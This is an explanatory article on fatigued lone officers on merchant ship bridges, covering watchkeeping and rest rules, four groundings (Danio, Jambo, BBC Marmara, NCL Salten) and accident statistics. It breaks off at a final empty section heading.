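# Lone watchkeepers on ships' bridges: fatigue, groundings and collisions

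## What does a watch on a ship's bridge consist of?

Officers on a merchant ship at sea divide the twenty-four hours between them into watches. During each watch, one qualified officer, the officer of the watch, is in charge of navigating the ship from the bridge, the wheelhouse that holds the steering controls, radar and charts. A lookout, whose only task is to watch and listen for danger, may join the officer. On many small cargo ships, the officer is alone on the bridge at night while an autopilot steers. Accident investigators have reported for decades that lone watchkeepers fall asleep or stop paying attention, and that the ship then holds its heading until it runs aground or hits another ship.

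Many of these ships work in the short-sea trade, carrying cargo on short routes with frequent port calls, such as those around north-west Europe.

### A quiet night

The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) reconstructed a night aboard the cargo ship Danio in its *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Danio off Longstone* (2014). The ship was 80 metres long and carried six people: the master, who commanded it, the chief officer, who was his deputy, an engineer, a cook and two seamen. It left Perth in Scotland on 15 March 2013 with timber for Belgium. After the pilot went ashore at 2000, the master set the autopilot to 143 degrees, roughly south-east, and was alone on the bridge for three hours. Shortly before 2300 he adjusted the heading slightly because the ship had drifted east of its planned track. The chief officer then relieved him and was also alone. By his own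 account, he copied route points for a later stage of the voyage from the electronic chart to the paper one, plotted the ship's position and, at 0100, wrote up the log. At 0330 the ship ran aground on the Farne Islands while he was asleep.

This watch was unremarkable until its last part, and the master's small correction shows what an autopilot leaves for the officer to do. A basic autopilot holds a heading, the direction the bow points. Wind and tide push the hull sideways, so a ship can hold its heading and still drift off its track, and the officer has to notice. More advanced equipment, called track control, steers along a planned route. The route is a chain of straight legs joined at waypoints, where the ship has to turn onto the next leg.

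The electronic chart shows the ship's satellite position as a moving mark beside the planned track. Only a certified type, ECDIS, may replace paper charts as the main means of navigation. Danio had an uncertified one, which was lawful as an aid as long as the officers navigated on paper. Other ships appear as radar echoes and, if they carry a transponder, as labelled symbols. In some waters a vessel traffic service, a shore station that tracks ships by radar and transponder, can also call the bridge by radio. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) notes in the draft guidance *ANNEX B* (2026) that local rules in most ports require ships to take part.

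STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping, sets out the officer's duties. The detail is in chapter VIII of its code, *Standards regarding watchkeeping*. Before taking over, relieving officers must let their eyes adjust to the dark and satisfy themselves about the ship's position, course and speed and the dangers they expect to meet. An officer who doubts that the relief is fit to take the watch must keep it and tell the master. After the handover, the new officer may not leave the bridge until someone else takes charge, and may not take on any duty that would interfere with safe navigation. The officer checks position, course and speed often enough to keep the ship on its plan, checks that the autopilot is steering the right course, and tests it by hand at least once a watch. The officer calls the master at once in fog, if traffic is worrying,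 or if an expected light does not appear.

The basic way to judge the risk of collision is to take repeated compass bearings of an approaching ship, as AMSA's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), the Australian maritime authority's reprint of the same code, sets out. If the bearing stays the same while the distance shrinks, both ships will reach the same point at the same time, and one of them has to act. Even if the bearing changes, a risk of collision can remain when the other ship is very large or already close. In coastal waters the officer must also fix the ship's own position frequently, by more than one method where possible, to detect any fault in the satellite position.

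On a clear night with little traffic, these tasks leave much of the hour empty, and the autopilot keeps steering even if nobody does them. Danio was making eight knots when it grounded. At that speed a ship covers 48 nautical miles in a six-hour watch. MAIB observed that Danio's officers had in practice stopped doing most of the required checks, which left them with "the un-stimulating activity of watching the vessel's progress" on a screen.

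### Two ways to divide the day

The length of a watch depends mainly on how many officers share the work. With three officers, each works four hours and then has eight off, twice a day, so the officer on watch from midnight to four is also on watch from noon to four. With two, usually the master and the chief officer, they alternate six-hour watches round the clock, a pattern called six-on, six-off. A ship whose only navigating officers are the master and one mate is called a two-watchkeeper ship.

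An officer on the three-way pattern spends 56 hours a week on watch, and an officer on six-on, six-off spends 84. Officers on small ships also have many other duties. Danio's chief officer supervised loading and unloading in port and was also the ship's safety and security officer, while the master dealt with surveys, inspections, the owners and the charterers. The ship had made ten port calls in the six weeks before it grounded, so every few days cargo work interrupted the watch pattern and changed when the chief officer slept.

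### The lookout rule

Under Rule 5 of the international collision regulations, every vessel must at all times "maintain a proper look-out by sight and hearing" and by every other means that suits the conditions, so that those on board can fully judge their surroundings and the risk of collision (US Coast Guard, *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*). The other means include radar and transponder signals, according to MCA's *MGN 369 (M+F) Amendment 1 Navigation*. The wording of Rule 5 on the Coast Guard's page, last revised in August 2024, matches what MAIB quoted ten years earlier.

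Rule 5 has no number of people in it. On its words alone, one alert officer could be a proper lookout. The number comes from STCW. Under *Standards regarding watchkeeping* the lookout must be able to give the task full attention, and a person who is steering does not count as the lookout except on small ships with a clear view all round. The officer of the watch "may be the sole lookout in daylight" on three conditions, which have to hold on each occasion:

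- somebody has assessed the situation carefully and established "without doubt" that it is safe;
- the assessment has taken full account of weather, visibility, traffic, nearby dangers and any traffic separation scheme (a system of one-way lanes for ships);
- help is immediately available to come to the bridge if anything changes.

The code permits a lone watch only in daylight, so it prohibits one at night, although no sentence says so explicitly. Under a separate paragraph on hours of darkness, the master and the officer are to consider their equipment and its limitations "when arranging lookout duty", which implies that there will be a lookout. MAIB interprets the code this way, as do the governments most relevant to the Danio case. Antigua and Barbuda, where the ship was registered, issued a directive in 2012 that required a lookout on the bridge throughout the hours of darkness to assist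 the officer of the watch.

The UK takes the same position. In a December 2022 notice, *Standards of Training, Certification & Watchkeeping Convention*, the MCA reminded owners and masters that it does not consider it safe for the officer to be the only lookout in darkness or restricted visibility. MCA (2025) repeated the point after a run of collisions and groundings, and called for a separate, dedicated lookout in those conditions. It added that alarms may support the lookout but may not replace it. These include the watch alarm, which sounds unless someone on the bridge shows activity within a set time.

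The STCW code also describes it as highly dangerous, on a ship under automatic steering, to let a situation develop until an officer without help has to stop looking out in order to take emergency action. A lone watchkeeper is in that position as soon as an emergency begins.

### Hours of rest

The rules limit working time by requiring every watchkeeper to have at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 and at least 77 in any seven days. The daily rest may be split into no more than two periods, one of them at least six hours long, with no more than 14 hours between consecutive periods. UK law has the same figures, which MCA's *MSN 1877 (M) Amendment 2 MLC 2006* (2022) sets out.

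These limits are loose by the standards of work ashore. A week has 168 hours, so an employer who gives the minimum 77 hours of rest may lawfully require up to 91 hours of work. Governments may also allow exceptions that cut the weekly rest to 70 hours for up to two consecutive weeks, and the master may suspend the schedule in an emergency, provided that the crew get adequate rest afterwards. An older labour convention, which both the UK and Antigua and Barbuda had adopted by the time Danio grounded, let states choose between these rest minimums and a cap of 72 hours' work a week. Six-on, six-off involves 84 hours of watches alone, so it is lawful only in states that chose the rest minimums.

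Even then the margin is small. The pattern gives each officer 12 hours off a day and 84 a week, against minimums of 10 and 77. One of the two six-hour breaks has to stay whole, because the officer must have one unbroken six-hour rest each day. All cargo work, paperwork, drills and inspections must therefore come out of the other break, and an average of one extra hour a day uses up the week's seven-hour margin. On 14 March 2013, the day Danio arrived in Perth, its chief officer kept two six-hour watches and then worked five hours on cargo, a total of 17 hours of work that left seven for rest.

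MAIB doubted whether anyone on this pattern could ever get the required six hours of unbroken rest, because they have only six hours between watches and also have to eat and wash in that time. This may be wrong in law, since MCA defines rest as all time outside work other than short breaks, so a meal eaten off watch would seem to count. But an officer on this pattern still cannot sleep for six hours between watches.

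Governments revised the rest limits in STCW at Manila in 2010 and kept the older daylight provision for the lookout. Both remain in force in 2026. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is rewriting STCW. According to the timetable in its *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*, IMO was working on the training chapters for deck and engine officers in February 2026 and does not expect to finish the rewrite before 2029 or 2030. Delegates at the February meeting separately began to consider whether the present rules on work and rest are effective, and a working group will continue until 2027, the classification society DNV reported in *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)*.

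### Who sets the crew, who inspects and who investigates

Danio belonged to a German company, flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, had a Polish master and a Russian chief officer, and ran aground in England. Such a mix of countries is normal in shipping, and it divides responsibility for a ship among several authorities.

The flag state, the country where the owner has registered the ship, sets the size of the crew. For cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages (gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight) it must issue a safe manning certificate, which states the smallest crew with which the ship may sail. The first move is the owner's. Under the UK's procedure, as MCA describes it, the owner works out the tasks on board, proposes a number and explains how that crew will cope with peak workload, emergencies and the hours-of-rest rules. The agency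 approves the proposal or sends it back. Its guidance on navigating officers comes to this:

| Trading area | Gross tonnage | Navigating officers, including the master |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 3,000 or more | 4 |
| Unlimited | 500 to under 3,000 | 3 |
| Unlimited | under 500 | 3, or 2 if the master keeps watch |
| Near-coastal | 3,000 or more | 3 |
| Near-coastal | 500 to under 3,000 | 3, or 2 if the master keeps watch |
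| Near-coastal | under 500 | 2 |

The fourth and fifth rows show that a coastal ship of 3,000 tons needs three navigating officers, while one just below that size may sail with two if the master stands watches. Danio measured 1,499 tons, and its certificate from Antigua and Barbuda required no third officer. MAIB found that the UK would have asked for the same crew in near-coastal trade and one more watchkeeper on unlimited voyages. Investigators and flag states have long disputed whether two officers are enough.

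Several bodies inspect ships. The flag state surveys its own ships. Auditors check the safety management system, the written procedures by which a company must run its ships. The port state, the country whose harbour a foreign ship enters, may send inspectors aboard and detain the ship if they find serious faults. The owner's audit of Danio, less than a month before the ship grounded, found nothing wrong. After the ship was salvaged, port state inspectors detained it at Blyth and listed 15 deficiencies, six of which concerned safe navigation. One was a single-handed watch at night near the coast with the watch alarm unused.

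Inspectors board a ship in port, so they learn about its night watches mainly from its records. The MCA can require a larger crew if the records show too little rest, and a certificate lapses if the ship persistently breaks the rest rules. Both measures depend on honest records, and in 2009 a port state inspection of Danio found falsified records.

Accident investigators have a narrower job. The sole objective of an MAIB investigation is to prevent future accidents by establishing causes and circumstances. MAIB may not set out to determine liability, and it may apportion blame only as far as that objective requires. Its reports are inadmissible in court proceedings whose purpose is to attribute liability or blame. MAIB can state causes with as much confidence as the evidence allows. For example, it judged it "probable" that Danio's chief officer fell asleep in the first hour of his watch.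 It can also criticise the owner, the auditors or the rules, and it can recommend changes but not order them. The regulator, MCA, handles prosecutions. It describes a collision that killed two people, after which its own investigation, separate from any by MAIB, led to the conviction of the master and the company.

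## What happens when a lone watchkeeper falls asleep?

When a lone watchkeeper falls asleep, the autopilot holds the heading and the engine keeps its speed, so the ship is safe as long as there is open water ahead. After that, its safety depends on whether somebody notices that the officer is asleep. On four cargo ships, Jambo (2003), Danio (2013), BBC Marmara (2021) and NCL Salten (2025), nobody noticed until the ship hit land.

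### Danio

Danio berthed at Perth at 1800 on 14 March 2013. The chief officer supervised loading until 2300, at the end of a 17-hour day, and then slept for five hours. Loading started again at 0600 and the ship sailed at 1725. At about 1800 the chief officer went to his cabin and slept for up to four hours before his next watch, which began at 2300 (midnight by the ship's clocks, which ran an hour ahead).

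That comes to nearly nine hours of sleep in the 24 hours before the watch, split into two periods, so one short night does not explain what happened. MAIB attributed it to cumulative fatigue, which it judged very likely. Port work had disrupted the chief officer's routine every fourth day, on average, for six weeks and possibly for all three months he had been aboard. The investigators inferred from his schedule and from research on watchkeepers that this had reduced the quality of his sleep, but they had no measurements of it.

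Before the handover, the master had changed the heading from 143 to 147 degrees to bring Danio back to its planned track. Once the ship reached the track, the heading needed to be changed again, or the ship would cross to the other side. Danio reached the track by 0007, but the chief officer left the heading as it was. From then on, the ship's course over the ground differed from the planned course by four degrees.

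The plan took Danio two miles east of Longstone, one of the Farne Islands. Between 0007 and 0330, the ship covered about 27 miles at eight knots. Over that distance, an error of four degrees puts a ship just under two miles off course, which was nearly the entire margin. The margin was already thin, since the official sailing directions then advised ships passing at night to stay in water at least 65 metres deep, about three miles out.

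During the watch, the chief officer sat down on the bridge sofa to put in antiseptic drops for an eye infection. He rested his head on the back of the sofa to keep the drops in, and fell asleep. MAIB could not establish when, but it was probably early, because he made no change of course during the whole watch and did not see the lighthouse on Inner Farne until after the grounding. The light has a range of 24 miles, and an alert officer could have seen it for almost three hours before the ship grounded. If he was asleep within the first hour, as the investigators thought probable, he slept on the sofa for about as long as he had slept in his cabin.

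The chart work he reported doing is weak evidence that he was awake any later. The paper chart showed positions for 0100 and 0300 that were about 0.9 and 2.7 miles east of the ship's actual positions. He admitted plotting the 0300 position after the accident, and MAIB considered it almost certain that he had plotted the 0100 position then too.

At 0330 the ship hit the rocks at eight knots. The impact woke the chief officer, who put both engines half astern, and the master, who came up and stopped them. The master telephoned the owner at about 0400 but did not tell the coastguard until 0431. A lifeboat tried and failed to tow the ship off near high water. Then gales set in, and Danio stayed aground for 12 days, until a tug pulled it clear on a spring tide. Nobody was hurt. The ship had 27 tonnes of gas oil aboard and was lying in a nature reserve, but the rocks had not damaged the fuel tanks.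 The shipyard replaced about 40 tonnes of steel, both rudders and both propellers, and the repairs lasted until the end of August.

Several safeguards should have prevented this. Each existed in some form on Danio, and none was working that night:

| Safeguard | State on the night | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Watch alarm | Switched off | The company had no written rule on using it. Master and chief officer were both new to the company, did not know the unit and could not recall anyone ever using it. The key that locks its settings stayed in the panel. |
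| Lookout | Nobody on the bridge | Danio never used one. A notice on the bridge named a seaman and the cook for the night watches, but the cook was not qualified, and the company gave no explicit instruction. |
| Position checks | None by radar or bearings | Both officers relied on the uncertified electronic chart. |
| Master's night orders | None | The last entry in the order book dated from January 2011. |
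| Rest records | False | The crew altered entries that broke the limits, so the records gave no warning of fatigue. |
| Company audit | Passed three weeks earlier | The auditor did not pick up the gap between the documents and what the crew did. |

The company's risk assessment, updated in December 2012, listed a lookout, a watch alarm and frequent position checks as protections against grounding. MAIB thought the owner almost certainly knew that lookouts were not being posted. It found that the alarm would probably have woken the chief officer and, if it had not, would have sounded in the master's cabin. It was less confident about a lookout, which it said "might" have prevented the accident. After the accident, the owner sent all its masters a standing order to use both a lookout and the alarm.

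### Jambo

Ten years earlier, Jambo, a ship on the same watch pattern, did have a lookout. The 88-metre cargo ship was bound from Dublin to Norway with a crew of seven and 3,300 tonnes of zinc concentrate. MAIB's report on the grounding and loss of Jambo (2003) gives the times of its last night in ship's time, an hour ahead of British summer time.

The chief officer took over at midnight on 29 June 2003. He had slept well that morning but could not sleep when he lay down after his evening meal. The master looked him over, as he would any relief, thought he was fit, and went to his cabin to watch television. The master knew he would lose the picture when the ship made its next turn, and when he lost it at 0025, he went to bed.

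A seaman was on the bridge with the chief officer from about 0200. The chief officer did not allow smoking there, so the seaman, a heavy smoker, smoked in the mess room when he made his rounds of the ship. At about 0355 he asked to go on his rounds again. The chief officer, who was tired by now, agreed and asked him to bring back a cup of Turkish coffee. While he waited, the chief officer walked about the bridge to stay awake. The seaman finished his rounds, had a coffee and a cigarette, and went to the ship's office to continue a maintenance job he had discussed earlier with the chief officer.

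Jambo's chief officer fell asleep between 0405 and 0415 and missed a planned turn. The navigation equipment's alarm for such turns was quiet, and it had no alarm for straying off the track. At 0515 the ship struck the Summer Isles, off north-west Scotland. The chief officer woke standing at the engine controls. A lifeboat took off all seven crew, and the ship sank at 0955.

MAIB asked the human sciences centre of QinetiQ, a British research company, to study the chief officer's hours and estimate how tired he was. QinetiQ found that he had worked about 12 hours a day for at least ten days. His last chance of a full night's sleep had been in Glasgow, four nights before the grounding. At sea he worked at night and in port mostly by day, so his body had little time to adjust to either. The specialists were not surprised that he could not sleep on his last evening, because the early evening is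 not a natural time for sleep.

QinetiQ also ran his April and May timesheets through a computer model of aircrew fatigue, adapted for ships. The model indicated very high fatigue in several of his duty periods, especially between 0200 and 0600. The specialists concluded that he had probably been at risk of falling asleep on many nights, not only the night of the accident. The June timesheets sank with the ship, so the model describes his usual working pattern but not the week of the accident, for which the investigators relied largely on his own account. The study still provides stronger evidence than the Danio investigation could, because it tests the explanation against two months of recorded hours.

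Jambo's chief officer worked two 18-hour days in a row in April, but MAIB concluded that his hours before the accident generally conformed with the rules, and that the rules' exemption for overriding operational conditions could cover his shortest rest periods. An honest inspector could therefore have passed his schedule, whereas Danio's crew had broken the rest limits and hidden it.

Jambo also shows a weakness in relying on a lookout when the officer of the watch can let the lookout leave the bridge. Fatigue impairs judgement as well as alertness, and MAIB thought it might have influenced the officer's decision to let the seaman go below. The only other protection would have been a watch alarm, which the rules did not yet require. Six of the manager's eight ships had one, but Jambo did not. Three days after the grounding, the company ordered one for the other ship without one.

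It was also light by the time of the grounding, and in late June the horizon off north-west Scotland stays visible all night. MAIB argued that a lone daylight watch meets the watchkeeping code's condition of being safe "without doubt" only if the other deck officers would learn without delay that the watchkeeper had become incapacitated. A lookout on call by radio is not enough, since a sleeping officer cannot call. On this reading, a lone watch needs a working alarm even in daylight.

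### BBC Marmara

BBC Marmara, which was 116 metres long, carried 12 people, more than either of these ships and four more than its safe manning certificate required. Three officers shared the watches, each working four hours on and eight off. The second officer, who fell asleep, had also been drinking. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of the general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) describes the night in unusual detail because the ship had a voyage data recorder, which stores sound from the bridge and the ship's movements.

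On 24 July 2021 a seaman learned that a member of his family had died, and from about 2030 he held a small wake in his cabin. The second officer spent three hours there drinking beer and Jägermeister before he relieved the master at midnight. Shortly afterwards two of the others came up to the bridge with three more cans of beer, which the master had given them. By 0058 they had left and the second officer was alone on the bridge.

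At 0210 the ship, heading north through the strait between Skye and the Outer Hebrides, missed a planned turn. Four minutes later the electronic chart sounded an alarm because the ship was too far from its track. The alarm sounded 15 times before the second officer, who had evidently been asleep, woke and altered course. His new heading of 070 degrees converged with the planned track of 062, so he needed to turn again when he reached it. From 0248 the recorder picked up loud snoring, and the ship crossed the track without turning. At 0330 an alarm sounded for danger ahead, and at 0332 the ship ran onto the island of Eilean Trodday at 11 knots.

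The amount he had drunk is unknown, and the ship's logs record no breath test after the grounding. MAIB thought he was probably significantly under the influence of alcohol even before the beer on the bridge, and that the alcohol made him more likely to fall asleep at an hour when people are sleepy anyway. MAIB's investigation concentrated on why he stayed asleep.

**No lookout was on the bridge when the ship grounded.** The company required one in darkness, and the watch schedule named an ordinary seaman. The logbook placed him on the bridge at the time, and his work records showed him on duty from midnight to four every night that month, but these entries were false. He had been at the wake as well. The crew had got used to writing such entries, partly because they believed they could not both maintain the ship and supply a lookout, even with four more people than the minimum.

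**The watch alarm worked, but the crew usually kept it off.** The officers found it a nuisance to reset. The company's written instructions required the alarm to be on whenever the ship was under way, but let the master decide whether to keep its key on the bridge. He left the key there, so anyone on watch could switch the alarm off.

**The coastguard saw the ship leave its route but did not call it until it had stopped.** After another cargo ship grounded nearby in 2020, the coastguard centre at Stornoway had added an alert zone to its traffic display to detect vessels leaving the recommended route. BBC Marmara set off the alert at 0237. The officer watching the display acknowledged it but took no further action because the ship was heading back towards the route. At about 0243 the ship passed a reporting point without making the required radio report. Aberdeen's coastguard was then on the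 telephone to Stornoway about a rescue, and the officer watching the traffic soon began helping with it. Illness and a staffing problem had reduced the planned team of five to three, and one of the three went for a meal at 0300. The next alarm went off at 0332 because the ship had stopped, and the officer called it at once.

MAIB noted that traffic in the area was light and that the team expected ships to follow the route without supervision. The officer ashore had much the same task as the officer on the bridge, watching a screen on which almost nothing happened, and an urgent job easily took priority over it.

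The electronic chart's off-track alarm could still have woken the officer in time, but somebody had loaded a different voyage plan from the approved one. For the last leg, the loaded plan allowed the ship to stray 1,000 metres on either side of the track. That zone overlapped the island, so the ship could run aground without setting off the alarm. The approved plan allowed only 710 metres on the island's side, and the alarm would have sounded before the impact. The alarm is meant for an officer who is awake, but it had already woken this one once. That time the wrong plan had helped him, because the approved limit there was 2,000 metres and the alarm would have sounded later.

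### NCL Salten

The evidence about NCL Salten comes from a criminal case, a port state inspection and press reports, and is thinner than what MAIB gathered on the other ships. At 0506 on 22 May 2025 the 135-metre container ship ran ashore at Byneset, near Trondheim in Norway, metres from a house. It had gone straight on, at a reported 16 knots, when it should have turned to starboard for the port of Orkanger. The second officer, alone on the bridge, told police that he had fallen asleep. The grounding set off a clay landslide, and residents had to leave their home for months. Tugs refloated the ship on 27 May.

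Port state inspectors then confirmed that the watch alarm had been off, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). They also ordered the owner to repair the alarm before the ship left port, so it might not have worked even if someone had switched it on.

Prosecutors charged both officers in June 2026. Skurtveit (2026), in *Kaptein og styrmann er tiltalte etter konteinarskipet gjekk på land i Trondheim*, reported that prosecutors accused the master of having no routines for the correct use of the alarm, of leaving port without activating it, and of taking its key with him when he went off watch. Removing the key is normally safer than leaving it on the bridge, as on Danio and BBC Marmara, where anyone could disable the alarm. Here, though, the alarm was still off when the master took the key, so the second officer could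 not have activated it.

It seems to have been an oversight. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*, the master told the court that he and the chief officer had been discussing a problem with the cargo and the ship's draught, and that he was still thinking about it when the second officer relieved him. He pleaded guilty, and on 21 August 2026 the district court gave him a 30-day suspended sentence with two years' probation. The prosecution had asked for 45 days. In the judgment, quoted by Levold (2026) in *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtinga*, the court called the failure an indefensible departure from the requirements of safe navigation, but found him inattentive rather than consciously careless or indifferent. The second officer denied negligence, and in August his trial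 was expected that autumn.

The defence argued that the ship was going so fast that it might have grounded even with the alarm on, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. That depends on when the second officer fell asleep, which the published accounts do not say. A regulated alarm can take up to 12 minutes to start warning the officer and another half-minute to reach the master's cabin. At 16 knots a ship covers more than three miles in that time. The defence's argument is plausible if he dozed off just before the turn, but the alarm would have had ample time to sound if he had been asleep for half an hour.

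A lookout had been on the bridge earlier. A contributor to *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway*, a discussion on a mariners' forum, says that the lookout went off watch at 0420, according to the second officer's statement or the logbook, and that the sun rose at 0356. A forum post is weak evidence for when the lookout left, but the sunrise time is easy to check and fits the latitude and date. If both times are right, he left 24 minutes after sunrise, and the ship ran ashore 46 minutes later, in full daylight. His departure may then have been lawful, if the conditions for a lone daylight watch were met. By the argument MAIB made after Jambo sank, they were not, because with the alarm off nobody else aboard would have learned that the officer was asleep.

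### Where the sequence can break

The four groundings followed much the same sequence. An officer took over the watch around midnight, either alone or with a lookout who later left. The ship's heading was safe only until the next turn or correction, and the officer fell asleep before making it. Nothing woke him in time, and the ship continued until it hit the shore.

The first opportunity to break this sequence is the handover, when the outgoing officer must judge whether the relief is fit. BBC Marmara's master could have stopped a man who had been drinking all evening from taking the watch. Fatigue is harder to see. Jambo's chief officer seemed fit at midnight but was asleep soon after four. The second opportunity comes when the lookout leaves the bridge or never arrives. The officer is still awake then, but on Jambo he was already tired enough to choose badly. On Danio and BBC Marmara there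 was no decision to make, because the crew had long since stopped using a lookout.

After a lone officer falls asleep, there is usually still time to prevent an accident. Danio ran for more than three hours after the missed course correction, Jambo for at least an hour after its officer dozed off, and BBC Marmara for 44 minutes after the snoring began. On all three ships, a watch alarm would have had time to wake the master if it had been switched on. It is uncertain whether an alarm would have had time to do so on NCL Salten.

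A call from shore is less dependable. In 2018 the cargo ship Priscilla was heading for rocks off northern Scotland. Its officer, who may have been asleep earlier in the watch, answered two radio warnings but did too little, and the ship grounded. In March 2022 Emma Janneke left its traffic lane in the Dover Strait with the master asleep, no lookout and the watch alarm off. MAIB reports that the shore station noticed and called several times by voice and digital alert, but did not wake him. The ship crossed a sandbank and passed within about 550 metres of a lightship. The master had been asleep for at least an hour and a half when the third officer came up to take over the watch.

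## How common are these accidents?

Nobody knows how often lone watchkeepers fall asleep, and there are only rough counts of the accidents that follow. The most useful are the three that MAIB has published since 2004. Each uses a different definition, so together they do not show a trend.

### MAIB's three counts

After a series of very similar accidents, MAIB reviewed its own files from 1994 to 2003. Its *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* (2004) covered merchant ships of more than 500 gross tonnage that were under way without a pilot. It included only accidents that MAIB had fully investigated or given a preliminary examination. *Common patterns in aggregated accident analysis charts from human fatigue-related groundings* (Akhtar and Utne, 2014) gives the number of reports on these accidents as 66.

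A third of the groundings involved a fatigued officer alone on the bridge at night. A third of all the night-time accidents involved a lone watchkeeper. Two thirds of the ships in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout.

The first of these figures concerns very few ships. MAIB had data on 23 that grounded. Eleven did so between midnight and 0600, and MAIB considered fatigue a factor in nine of those. Eight of the nine had five features in common:

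- the ship carried only two watchkeeping officers;
- nobody had posted a lookout;
- an autopilot was steering;
- the ship had no watch alarm, or the crew were not using it;
- the officer was alone and had fallen asleep.

"A third" therefore seems to mean eight of 23 ships, or 35%. With so few ships, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 55%, and it assumes a random sample of groundings, which this was not.

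Danio had all five features too, but the list is weaker evidence about causes than it looks. The second and fifth items overlap, since an officer without a lookout is usually alone. A lookout or a working alarm would often wake a sleeping officer, so groundings of this kind will mostly involve ships that had neither. The list describes how a sleeping officer goes unnoticed, but a ship could have the first four features every night for years without running aground.

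MAIB used the study to argue for a third watchkeeping officer, and it updated the count when it investigated the Danio grounding. Applying the same selection criteria to the period from the study's publication in July 2004 to June 2013, MAIB found 12 more groundings, or 13 including Danio, in which it considered fatigue the main reason the watchkeeper had fallen asleep. In nine of the 12, the officer had been working six hours on, six hours off. The 12 groundings in these nine years can't be compared directly with the nine in the previous ten, because the earlier figure covers only the hours from midnight to 0600 and the later one covers all hours.

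MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (November 2023) gives the third count. It covers the 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts (a contact is a ship striking a fixed object such as a quay) that MAIB had completed since June 2009, when watch alarms first became mandatory. In 20 of them, about a quarter, the officer was the sole watchkeeper in darkness or restricted visibility, or somebody had disabled the alarm, or both. The count measures missing safeguards rather than fatigue, so it includes officers who were alone at night but wide awake. Fatigue appears only among the "other factors", next to alcohol and the use of electronic charts. The count may also be low for the early years, because ships under 3,000 tons had until at least July 2013 to fit an alarm, and before then many had none to disable.

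The first two counts leave out fishing vessels and small coasters, where these accidents also happen. The fishing vessel Crystal Stream grounded in Loch Fyne on 6 June 2025 and was a total loss. With the investigation report, MAIB published *Is your watch alarm operational?*, a warning to the fishing industry about lone watchkeeping and fatigue.

MAIB's yearly statistics cover far more accidents, but in far less detail. Significant collisions and groundings of merchant ships "show no sign of reducing", according to the annual report for 2024 as reproduced in IIMS's *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published*. Maritime Journal's *Fatigue, collisions and understaffed crews* gives 26 collisions and 16 groundings in 2024 among UK merchant ships of 100 gross tonnage or more. Nautilus Federation's *MAIB 2025 data shows persistent risk of accidents* lists 67 collisions and 64 contacts for 2025, with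 groundings less frequent than either. The numbers are small enough to vary a good deal by chance from year to year, and they include groundings from every cause, such as engine failure and bad weather.

### The European figures

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) keeps a database of accidents reported by EU states, Iceland and Norway. EMSA's *Safety Analysis of EMCIP Data* (2022) covers 8,800 collisions, groundings and contacts of cargo, passenger and service ships between June 2011 and the end of 2021. About 78% of those investigated were linked to "human action", but that category includes any act or omission by anyone, so the figure doesn't show how many involved a sleeping officer.

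The time of day is more useful, because accidents caused by sleep should bunch in the early hours. Adding up EMSA's hourly figures gives the last three rows here:

| Accidents | Total | Midnight to 0559 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundings in MAIB's 2004 study | 23 | 11 | 48% |
| All European groundings | 2,536 | 487 | 19% |
| European groundings in territorial seas | 791 | 171 | 22% |
| European collisions in the open sea | 260 | 97 | 37% |

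These six hours are a quarter of the day, so if groundings were equally likely at any hour, a sample of 23 would have 11 or more in that period only about 1.5% of the time. The cluster in MAIB's study is therefore probably not due to chance. In the European data, however, groundings are slightly less frequent in the small hours than during the rest of the day.

The two results can both be right. EMSA's figures include ferries, tugs, and ships manoeuvring in port or with a pilot aboard, and much of that traffic moves by day. But the small hours do not stand out even in territorial seas, away from the harbours, where one would expect them to if sleeping officers caused a large share of Europe's groundings.

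Collisions in the open sea are more common at night. EMSA reports that around 43% happen "between 00:00 and 06:00", but this is correct only if the hour after 06:00 is included. The share for the six hours alone is 37%. Tired or inattentive watchkeepers would produce this pattern, but darkness might too, because it makes small or badly lit vessels harder to see.

Gould and Koefoed, cited by Akhtar and Utne, give a more direct estimate. They found that watchkeepers falling asleep played a part in at least eight of 88 groundings in Norwegian waters in 2006. That is 9%, about a quarter of the share in MAIB's study.

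### Which accidents get investigated

Much of the gap between 9% and a third could come from how investigators choose their cases. In 2004 MAIB received about 1,500 reports of accidents and incidents, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *MAIB Annual Report 2004*. It carried out 31 full investigations and 34 preliminary examinations, which together equal about 4% of the reports. In EMSA's data, also about 4% of accidents (370 of 8,800) had an investigation detailed enough to analyse.

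Few accidents are investigated, and those that are tend to be the more serious ones. EU law obliges states to investigate every casualty classed as very serious. Such casualties made up 1.4% of the accidents in EMSA's analysis but 22% of those investigated. Marine incidents, which endanger a ship without amounting to a casualty, made up 19% of the reports but less than 1% of the investigations.

A ship whose officer is asleep usually reaches the shore at full speed, whereas one that touches bottom while manoeuvring in port is moving slowly and may have little damage. Groundings caused by sleep are therefore likely to be investigated more often than others, and MAIB's figure of a third is probably too high for groundings in general.

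The Norwegian 9% may be too low. Without a thorough investigation, the only evidence that the officer was awake is often his own word, and an officer who has run his ship aground has reasons to claim he was awake. Akhtar and Utne report that researchers generally agree that percentages taken from accident data understate fatigue.

MAIB's 12 groundings in nine years average a little over one a year, but that counts only those it investigated. Applying the Norwegian share to the fewer than 64 groundings in the 2025 data gives at most five or six. Very roughly, then, perhaps a handful of the merchant ships in MAIB's annual statistics run aground each year with the officer asleep. The true figure could be higher, because the Norwegian share is a minimum.

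### Watches that end safely

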